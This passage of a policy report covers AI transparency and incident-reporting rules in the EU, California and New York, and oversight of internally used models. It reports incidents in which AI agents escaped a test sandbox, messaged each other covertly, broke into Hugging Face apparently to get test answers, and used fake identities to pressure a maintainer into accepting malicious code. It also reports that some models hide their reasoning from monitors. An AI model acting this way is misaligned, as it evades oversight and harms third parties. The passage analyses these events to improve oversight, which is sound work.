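Europeans can also read the reports that companies publish for California, which partly makes up for the weakness of the Code's public summaries. But both state laws apply only above 10^26 operations, so the earlier example model, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would need a Model Report for the AI Office but no transparency report in either state. Its provider could therefore release a systemic-risk model without publishing any safety report if it decided that a public summary was not necessary under the Code. This gap could affect some very capable models, because Anthropic's own figures, which Kaplan published in December, put most Claude models released in 2026 below 10^26.

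### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies answer questions about how they identify risks, test and secure their systems, and manage incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. These reports mostly describe how a company manages AI in general, whereas a Model Report covers a particular model.

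Bogen and colleagues reviewed the first 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Many of the framework's 39 questions asked whether an organisation did something, so a company could say it had a privacy policy without explaining what the policy required. Most reports didn't clearly separate existing practices from plans, and they rarely included figures, such as error rates, that would show whether a practice worked.

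Some of the companies under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than others and linked to their own policy documents. Linking saves them work, but readers have to find the answer in a long document that the company may later change.

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 in May, with simpler questions and separate sets for model developers, application developers and organisations that use AI. This should make reports easier to compare, but *Unmitigated?* (2026) finds that the new version still doesn't ask which AI risks an organisation faces or which safeguards address each one. A company could therefore describe its process for managing risk without naming any risks.

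By late November 2026, the OECD had listed 35 reports for the year, compared with 25 for 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies that reported in both years. Amazon and Mistral had pledged to use version 2.0 but did not yet have a 2026 report on the list. The OECD doesn't verify any of the reports, so a listing shows only that the company answered the questions.

### How much companies publish

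*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scores 13 major developers on what they make public. Of its 100 one-point indicators, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers gathered the information for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, and gave companies a chance to clarify their practices.

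| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Seven companies in the middle, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, averaged 36. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models and with what effects. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which readers need to know to judge whether a high test score reflects ability or memory.

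The fall from 58 to 41 probably overstates the decline in openness. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. Leaving out the four companies scored for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) would also raise the 2025 average to about 49, erasing almost half of the fall. However, some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

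These scores are also a poor guide to whether the new laws work. The models scored included OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, which came out before the EU's duties began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. The index also counts only what companies publish, so a company that gave the AI Office a perfect Model Report but published nothing would score badly.

Studies of model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside their models, find similar gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on the platform Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 60% covered unsuitable uses. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored the cards of 26 models that can write code on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as data and labour practices. The average score was 1.77 out of 5, and 55% of the individual scores were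 zero. Developers seem to document what helps people run a model more readily than what might discourage them from using it.

### Results that readers can't compare or check

A published score is of limited use without the test conditions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 213 results for GPT-5 from 19 organisations and found that 202 lacked at least one of two basic settings: the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. On a set of maths problems called MATH-500, reported scores for GPT-5 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. The gap probably comes from how each organisation set up the test, but a reader who saw only one score would have no reason to suspect that a gap existed.

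System cards, which describe a model together with its safeguards, have the same problem on a larger scale. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) finds that companies use different sections, metrics and risk categories, which makes it hard for buyers to compare suppliers. Most cards focus on the model and omit other parts of the system that affect security, such as access controls and activity logs, and few record failures and fixes after release.

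A standard disclosure form would help, but it could encourage providers to tune their models to whatever it measures. A reasonable compromise would be a small set of common tests with fixed settings, and a section where each provider reports results from the tests that best fit its own model. The AI Office could ask for these results without publishing the sensitive parts.

Reports can also come too late to be useful. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an experimental model and published its model card about three weeks later, after developers had begun building on it. California now requires the report by the time of deployment. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the law doesn't count giving a model to others to develop or evaluate it as deployment. A company might argue that this exception covers an "experimental" public release,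 but that argument would be hard to defend if anyone could use the model for ordinary work.

### Does transparency change what companies do?

California's SB 53 relies heavily on transparency. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls the law "very light-touch" and describes transparency as its means of ensuring safety and accountability. But the legislature's own findings in *California SB 53* (2025) state that safety will also depend in part on developers taking due care, and the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act contains almost the same sentence.

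The clearest evidence about outside scoring is that it can get companies to publish more, at least for a while. In 2024, companies gave the Transparency Index new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and some set up internal processes to produce it. This doesn't show that the companies became safer, since a company can publish its energy use without reducing it.

The Hiroshima reports provide some evidence about conduct. Bogen and colleagues found that preparing a report could help an organisation clarify responsibilities and find gaps in its policies. But these organisations had volunteered, and the study didn't measure what they changed afterwards.

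Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored highest on the Transparency Index, perhaps because business customers ask for documentation before they buy. Signatories of the Code also scored slightly higher than other companies, but that may be because more open companies are more willing to sign.

SB 53 can influence conduct more directly because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Suppose a company promises not to release a model with more than a 1% yearly risk of a catastrophic cyberattack, and then releases one it estimates at 3%. It would break the law even though the law sets no risk limit of its own. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

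This encourages companies to keep their promises, but also to make vague ones. If a company promises only to "consider risks carefully", it is very hard to show that it broke its promise. A company could also raise its limit from 1% to 5% and publish the change up to 30 days later, possibly after releasing the model. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring measurable limits, as the Code does with its risk tiers.

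A better test of transparency would look at companies' decisions, such as whether they delay a release or strengthen safeguards after a bad result. Researchers could compare how often companies do this before and after a publication duty begins, using developers just below California's revenue threshold as a comparison group. So few companies train frontier models that researchers could detect only a large effect. Companies would also have to disclose the releases they delayed, not only those they approved.

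## Overseeing models during development and internal use

A Model Report for the AI Office and a transparency report in California are due when a company releases a model. By then its staff may have been using the model for months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before launching it. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026.

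Some models never reach the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using a model "heavily" for coding, agent work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it.

### Why release is a late starting point

An internal model often has broader permissions and fewer safeguards than a released one. It may be able to change training code, access security systems or write the data that the next model is trained on. Staff may also use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safety filters.

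Delaney and colleagues describe three main harms. Someone could use the model to carry out a cyberattack or develop a weapon. The model or an employee could sabotage research, for example by corrupting the training data of the model's successor. Either could also copy the model's parameters out of the company, where the developer's safeguards would no longer apply.

Internal models can also speed up AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. A company with such a model has a reason to keep it from competitors, so outsiders may know least about the most capable models.

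### What the Code requires before release

The Code's duties begin during development. Signatories must set "trigger points" at which they run extra, lighter tests. The European Commission's text suggests basing the trigger points on time, training compute, stage of development, number of users, the computing power a model uses to answer, or the model's access to tools. Each provider chooses its own and justifies them in its Framework.

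Suppose the earlier example model, with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, trains at a steady pace for 90 days. Its provider could test it:

- after every 10^25 FLOP, which would be on days 25, 50 and 75;
- before the first 50 employees use it, and again before 1,000 do;
- before it can browse the internet or change training code;
- every four weeks while staff are using it.

The lighter tests can be automated and need not meet the Code's full standards for model evaluations. If one gives a worrying result, the provider may have to test more deeply or go through the full assessment cycle. The triggers based on access are probably the most important, because new tools can make a model more dangerous without further training.

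Signatories must also protect a model's parameters throughout its lifecycle, until they publish or securely delete them. They can phase in security measures as the model becomes more capable.

The AI Office receives some information before release. Suppose the provider decides on 1 March 2027 to train the example model. Under the Act's and the Code's deadlines, it would have to notify the Commission by 15 March and confirm its Framework by 12 April, and the Office would have the Framework by 19 April. If the release were in September, the provider would also meet the requirement to confirm the Framework at least two weeks beforehand. But the Framework describes the provider's general procedures, so the Office might not learn how this model had behaved until it received the Model Report in September.

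The Code also has a gap for internal use. It requires systemic risks to be acceptable during development and use as well as at release, but it requires the full assessment only before release or when something undermines the reasons given in a Model Report. A model that a company never releases has no Model Report, so it could remain in internal use indefinitely with only the lighter tests.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

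In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them in a restricted environment without direct internet access and turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research prototype that the company never intended to release carried out most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

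| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May | AI agents left messages for each other on an internal service, and some reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this around 26 May |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | The service had failed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Incident responders, who took it offline |
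| 7–8 July | Hacking tests resumed, and agents reached the internet again | OpenAI did not detect this at the time |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped them |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its tests to the break-in | OpenAI, which informed Hugging Face |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July but did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July, almost eight weeks after its staff first saw warning signs. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating with each other.

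OpenAI stopped the hacking test, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype. It also expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning and actions. The new system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If they can't rule out a serious problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its detection after studying the incident, so the system may be worse at catching behaviour nobody has seen before. The rule on pausing may matter just as much, because on 27 June staff let the test continue even though the alert had worked.

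Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the break-in as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill would require large developers to be technically able to throttle their models. The Chinese business news article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

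Benifei's complaint doesn't show that OpenAI broke a reporting deadline. The Code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its model to the breach on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July, if this duty covers an unreleased model. The AI Office also had no enforcement powers until 2 August, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

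### Mythos 5 in a British government test

On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in which agents tried to solve a challenge on a simulated network. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

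In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, so the agents did not break out of a restricted environment. Some instructions were also faulty and led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge by permitted means. This explains only part of the behaviour, because some agents that had everything they needed also went beyond what was permitted. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often Mythos 5 would behave like this elsewhere.

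AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within an hour. By then, the unauthorised activity had lasted up to three days. AISI notified GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, and other affected parties, and worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation. AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test, and requires staff to justify any internet access. It has also scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

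Anthropic has reported four other incidents, all in hacking tests built by one outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the open internet by mistake. A later search of Anthropic's transcripts found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

In all these incidents, the risk came from testing itself, so a rule requiring companies to test a model before using it would not be enough unless it also covered how they contain and monitor the tests.

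### Does the AI Act apply before release?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market or in service. According to Uuk, the *New York Times* described the Hugging Face break-in as a murky case for enforcement because of this exemption. The Code, by contrast, calls for risk management throughout the lifecycle, including development before release. The Act also requires providers of systemic-risk models to address risks that arise from development.

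These provisions are easiest to reconcile when a company plans to release the model. Article 52 can require the company to notify the Commission before training ends, so the Act has some effect on unreleased models. Under the Commission's guidelines, the lifecycle also begins at the main training run. Together, these points are good support for the view that a provider must manage systemic risk while it develops a model for the EU market.

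It is harder to say whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) considers the question open and analyses both sides. The main argument for an exemption is that the Act applies to general-purpose models once a provider places them on the market. Its definition also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. According to Recital 97, the duties also do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

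The strongest argument for coverage also relies on Recital 97:

1. To do useful work inside the company, the model needs an interface and tools, which make it part of an AI system.
2. The company puts that system into service when its staff start to use it.
3. Under the recital, a provider that puts its own model into service as part of its own system should count as having placed the model on the market.

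Article 2(6) separately exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly because it contains the words "specifically" and "sole". A general-purpose model that a company's legal department also uses would probably not qualify.

The argument that the Act applies seems fairly strong for a model that staff use every day, but weaker for a prototype under test, since Article 2(8) expressly exempts testing. A model used only in California may also fall outside the Act, because the definition of putting a system into service covers a company's own use "in the Union". Pistillo suggests that the Act could still apply if employees in Europe used the system's output.

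On this reading, OpenAI's prototype was probably exempt in July. GPT-5.6 Sol is less likely to have been exempt, because the exemption ends once a model is on the market and Stan describes it as a flagship model. Mythos 5 was available only by invitation, but supplying a model to a few selected customers in the EU could still count as placing it on the market.

The Commission treats releases from one pre-training run as the same model, which could bring some other internal models into scope. OpenAI's technical report describes a second unreleased model that gained unauthorised control of the company's systems on 19 July. It belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI released in September. If both came from the same pre-training run, the AI Office could reasonably treat the July events as part of Astra's development and expect OpenAI to cover them in Astra's Model Report.

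The Code can't close the gap by itself, because it can't extend the Act to models that the law exempts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the incidents. The Commission's response may show which reading it favours, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

### US state laws on internal use

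California's SB 53 is clearer because it expressly mentions internal use. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also review their safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act contains almost the same text.

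These laws require developers to have a plan and follow it, but Delaney and colleagues point out that they set no minimum standard for the plan. Charnock and colleagues add that SB 53 doesn't specify what information about internal models a developer should disclose. A summary every three months can also come too late. OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for each other on 12 May and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, so all of this could have happened between two summaries.

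### If companies stop releasing their best models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November 2026 that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen unnamed sources describe a debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders think researchers can solve the control problems, while others want training to stop.

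OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility starts in training, and that it may slow down or hold back. It cited a recent model whose pre-training it had delayed to improve security. The article can't show how widespread the fears are, but neither company disputed them in its reply.

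Withholding a dangerous model from the public prevents some misuse. But if developers withheld their most capable models while continuing to use them for research, duties triggered by release would never apply to those models.

The sources also told Mills that some advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, OpenAI's new monitoring will become less reliable, because it depends partly on what models write about their own reasoning. OpenAI could still monitor the models' actions.

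### Three ways to extend oversight

Article 52 already requires notice of some large training runs. If it covered every run above a compute threshold, whether or not the company planned a release, regulators would at least know that a model existed. Such notices would be easy to file, and regulators could keep them confidential to protect companies' plans. But regulators would learn little from them about what a model could do or how staff were using it. For example, a notice about OpenAI's prototype would not have alerted anyone to the agents' messages.

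Reports on internal use would give regulators much more information. Delaney and colleagues propose that a company write one whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would cover harmful actions by the model and by insiders, and examine the means, motive and opportunity for each. For example, tests of a model's hacking skills would show its means, past cheating would be evidence of motive, and its access to training code would create an opportunity. Companies would share details of their protections against insiders only with regulators, because publishing them could help a malicious employee.

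Charnock and colleagues suggest more specific questions, such as how long agents work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Suppose agents and staff make 1,000 changes a week and experts review 90% of them, leaving 100 unreviewed. If the total rises to 5,000 a week a few months later and experts review 60%, they review 3,000 changes instead of 900 but leave 2,000 unreviewed. A regulator would need both the share and the total to see this increase.

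Companies may object that such details expose trade secrets or reveal how to evade safeguards. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish only summaries and give the rest to regulators or trusted outside experts. Companies would also update benchmark results after each major internal model update, or every 90 days if that came sooner. But a company would still be describing its own safeguards, and might not know about their flaws. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a researcher from METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

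Requiring tests before internal use would be the most direct safeguard but also the most disruptive. Companies train many experimental versions, and a three-week external test of each would greatly slow research. A better rule would require tests only before a large increase in capability or access. A company could first test a model in isolation with a few staff, then give it internal tools, and only later let it use the internet or change training code. At each step, the company would need live monitoring and someone with clear authority to stop the work.

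Of the three, staged testing would have been most likely to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, but only if OpenAI had treated the warnings in May and June as reasons not to continue. Reports on internal use are probably the easiest to introduce, because SB 53 already requires a basic version. The EU could start by stating that the Code's trigger points and risk limits also apply to models that a company uses only internally, although it might have to amend the Act to make that enforceable.

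## Monitoring released models, reporting incidents and withdrawing models

After release, customers and criminals use a model in ways its testers never tried. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must therefore monitor each model for as long as they offer it, reassess its risks when something important changes, and report serious incidents. If a risk becomes unacceptable, they may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

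### What each party can see

Providers can see the most about how people use a model when it is hosted, meaning that it runs on servers they control. They can search their logs for attempts to get around safeguards, or for many accounts that behave alike. The European Commission's text of the Code also suggests user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties (payments for finding flaws), and searches of public forums and known malware. Signatories must consider these methods but need not use them all. If they build products on their own model, they must monitor it in those products too.

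Logs record what a model wrote but rarely what happened next. A hospital might discover months later that a diagnostic tool missed a tumour and complain to the tool's seller, while the model's provider would have only a record of an ordinary-looking answer about a scan. If five tools built on the same model make the same mistake, each seller may treat it as an isolated error.

| Who | Can usually see | Usually can't see |
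|---|---|---|
| Provider of a hosted model | Requests, answers, the model's hidden reasoning, patterns across accounts | What happened after an answer |
| Provider of an open-weight model | Public posts, malware, published research | Private use |
| Downstream provider | Complaints and results from its own product | Other products built on the model |
| Outside researchers | The model's answers to their own tests, traces on public websites | Logs and unpublished incidents |

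Signatories must tell downstream providers and users how to report incidents, but the Code can't oblige companies that haven't signed it to report them. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, but it may produce few reports for now because the EU has postponed its rules for these systems.

Providers can find some failures in released models by studying how users react. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find and diagnose failures from users' responses. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but probably only those that a user notices and objects to. It would probably miss cases where a model gives a criminal a working exploit, because the criminal won't complain, and failures by agents running unattended, because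 no user is there to react.

Signatories also give outside evaluators free access to check models after release. This access normally includes the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. A provider must not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

Researchers without special access can find problems too. In September 2026 a group led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages there. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Its leaders had known for weeks, so the researchers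 contributed mainly by making it public.

### When a provider must reassess its model

The Code gives five examples of developments that can undermine a provider's argument for accepting a model's risks, and so require it to update the Model Report:

- A condition that the report named in advance has occurred.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or access have changed, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
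- Customers use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New evidence, such as a better test, suggests that the original assessment was wrong.

Because of the fourth example, an incident at one company can require updates at several others.

The provider in the hospital example can state the first kind of condition in numbers. It assumed that 20 criminal groups would try when it estimated a yearly risk of 4.4%. By the same formula, the risk passes its 10% limit if 47 groups try. The risk also passes that limit if testers posing as criminals get past the safeguards in 24% of attempts instead of 10%, since the provider triples that rate to be cautious.

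The provider can measure the testers' success rate again whenever a new jailbreak appears. Counting criminal groups is harder because the provider can count only those it recognises in its logs. If it recognises about half of them, it should reassess when it has found 24 rather than waiting until it has found 47.

The provider can reuse any still-valid parts of the old assessment in the new one. It must send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of confirming it, with a log of what changed and why.

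The six-month updates cover only a provider's most capable models. If the provider released the hospital model on 1 February 2027 and changed it afterwards, an update would be due by 1 August. But if a much better model came out in June, the February model could stop needing six-month updates while hospitals still relied on it. The provider would then have to update the report only if it learned of something that undermined its argument, so good monitoring is more important for older models.

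Signatories must also review the Framework at least every 12 months after a model's release. They check whether its procedures are still adequate and whether staff have followed them.

### What counts as a serious incident

The AI Act, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.

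Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Commitment 9 of the Code sets specific deadlines for these reports. The deadlines run from the day the provider learns, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved, so they can start long after the incident.

| Result | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
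| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The deadline for reporting a breach is shorter than the one for reporting a death, presumably because an attack may still be spreading and the authorities can help to stop it.

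Suppose criminals use the hospital model to steal patient records, and the hospitals keep running:

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 May | The criminals copy the records. |
| 10 May | Investigators send the provider evidence that its model wrote the exploit, and its logs support this. The five days begin. |
| 15 May | The initial report is due. It gives the dates, the harm and victims, the chain of events, the model and its role, the provider's response, and what it recommends the authorities do. |
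| 12 June and 10 July | Updates are due, because the provider must send one at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved. |
| 20 July | The provider has blocked the method, done what it can to repair the harm, and reassessed the risk. The incident counts as resolved. |
| 18 September | The final report is due, 60 days after resolution. It includes the root cause, the inputs and outputs involved, the safeguards that failed, and any related pattern, such as earlier near misses. |

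If the attack had also done serious and irreversible damage to the hospitals' operations, the first report would have been due on 12 May. The provider must keep its records for at least five years. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies slightly less reluctant to report early.

The reporting rules have two weaknesses. First, a provider that monitors badly may never learn that its model was involved in an incident, in which case the reporting deadline never starts. The Code counters this by requiring signatories to check sources such as police reports, news and social media. Second, the Act's definition of a serious incident does not list cybersecurity breaches as a separate category, so a company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that a breach without one of the four results doesn't qualify. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident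 Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

OpenAI's reports show that the duty to report an incident depends heavily on the meaning of "serious". According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office but filed no formal report on another episode, in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the attempt. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly.

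Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki episode, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a named Commission spokesperson who confirmed receiving a report. The spokesperson would not say when it arrived. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is still assessing the two companies' replies to its questions about their summer incidents.

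The Next Web points out that a model can behave in ways nobody intended without causing measurable harm, and that no deadline clearly applies in such cases. Near misses can trigger a Model Report update, but they have no reporting deadline of their own. A short quarterly list of near misses sent to the AI Office would fill much of this gap and take little work to prepare. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected confidential reports of near misses and other hazards since 1976, is a useful precedent.

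### Reporting rules elsewhere

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven choices in designing a reporting system: its goal, who sends and receives reports, which incidents count, whether harm must already have occurred, how authorities enforce reporting, whether reports can be anonymous, and what happens after a report. California and New York define reportable incidents similarly to each other, but quite differently from the EU.

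California's law, as recorded in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to four kinds of "critical safety incidents": access to or theft of a model's parameters that leads to death or injury; loss of control that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

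New York's definition is almost the same, but its deadline is much shorter, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley.

| Rules | First report due | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days after the provider learns of its model's involvement | Yes |
| California | 15 days after discovery | Yes, except for deception by a model |
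| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | Yes, except for deception by a model |
| OECD common reporting framework | No deadline, because it is voluntary | No |

Both states also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

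The theft of patient records would be reportable under the Code but probably not in either state, even if the model were large enough for their laws to apply. Nobody was hurt, and damage of €300 million, the provider's earlier estimate for a hospital attack, is well below the $1 billion threshold. The Code would also set a five-day deadline for reporting the theft of a model's parameters, but California's first category would cover it only if someone was injured. The states are stricter about deception, because a developer may have to report a model that disabled its own monitoring even if the developer caught it in time.

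The OECD's framework gives countries a common format for describing incidents so that they can compare them. The OECD also defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which is similar to a near miss in the Code. In draft guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) aims to align the AI Act's incident monitoring with the OECD framework where possible. That guidance doesn't cover systemic-risk models, for which the Commission published a separate reporting template in November 2025.

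### How many incidents are there?

No authority has yet published totals under these laws. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's will follow from January 2028. Both will contain only anonymised, combined information, and California exempts the underlying reports from its public records law.

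The AI Incident Database keeps the best-known public count, collecting news stories and grouping those about the same event. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to figures from Stanford's AI Index repeated in FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026). These incidents involve all kinds of AI, and most would fall far below the legal thresholds.

Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told TIME that the 55% increase partly reflects more media attention. If journalists had covered 10% of incidents in 2024 and 15.5% in 2025, the count would have risen by the same amount with no change in the number of incidents. The count also isn't adjusted for growth in the number of people using AI, so the rise doesn't show that AI became 55% more dangerous.

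The AI Incident Database's coverage depends on where its editors search. Its roundup for May to July describes how an editor noticed reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo and then searched older local news (AI Incident Database, 2026). The search added incidents that media outside the country had barely covered. A researcher comparing countries by their incident totals might wrongly conclude that Kosovo had an unusually severe problem.

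The OECD's incident monitor also relies on news, and uses AI to write summaries. One entry from November 2026 concerns a Nigerian police official's warning about AI-generated fake news. Such an entry is useful for spotting trends, but it doesn't describe a specific event that a provider could investigate. Databases built from news will also omit most near misses inside companies, so regulators have good reason to collect reports of these directly.

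### Harm that no single incident reveals

Incident reports work best when someone can connect a particular output to a particular harm, so they work badly for social harms that have several causes and are spread thinly over many people.

Suppose a companion chatbot has 10 million users and raises their yearly risk of severe depression from 5% to 5.1%. Of the 510,000 cases among its users each year, the chatbot would have caused 10,000, or one in 51, and patients' records would not show which ones. The provider could investigate any single case and reasonably decide that it had no incident to report.

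A study could detect the effect across the whole group, but it would need about 750,000 people with the chatbot and as many without it to have an 80% chance of finding a difference this small at the usual level of statistical significance. Even then, a simple comparison could mislead researchers, because lonely people may be both more likely to use a companion chatbot and more likely to become depressed.

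Random assignment would solve this second problem. A provider introducing a new feature, for example, could give it to a random half of users first and compare the two groups. But providers usually do not know which users became ill, and health services usually do not know which patients used the feature, so researchers would need a lawful way to link the two sets of data. People also use several companies' models along with social media, so a study might show that chatbots in general do harm without showing how much any one model contributed.

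Harm to democracy is even harder to measure, because nobody can rerun an election without the model. Researchers can test in an experiment whether a model changes people's opinions, but they need further assumptions to estimate its effect on a national vote.

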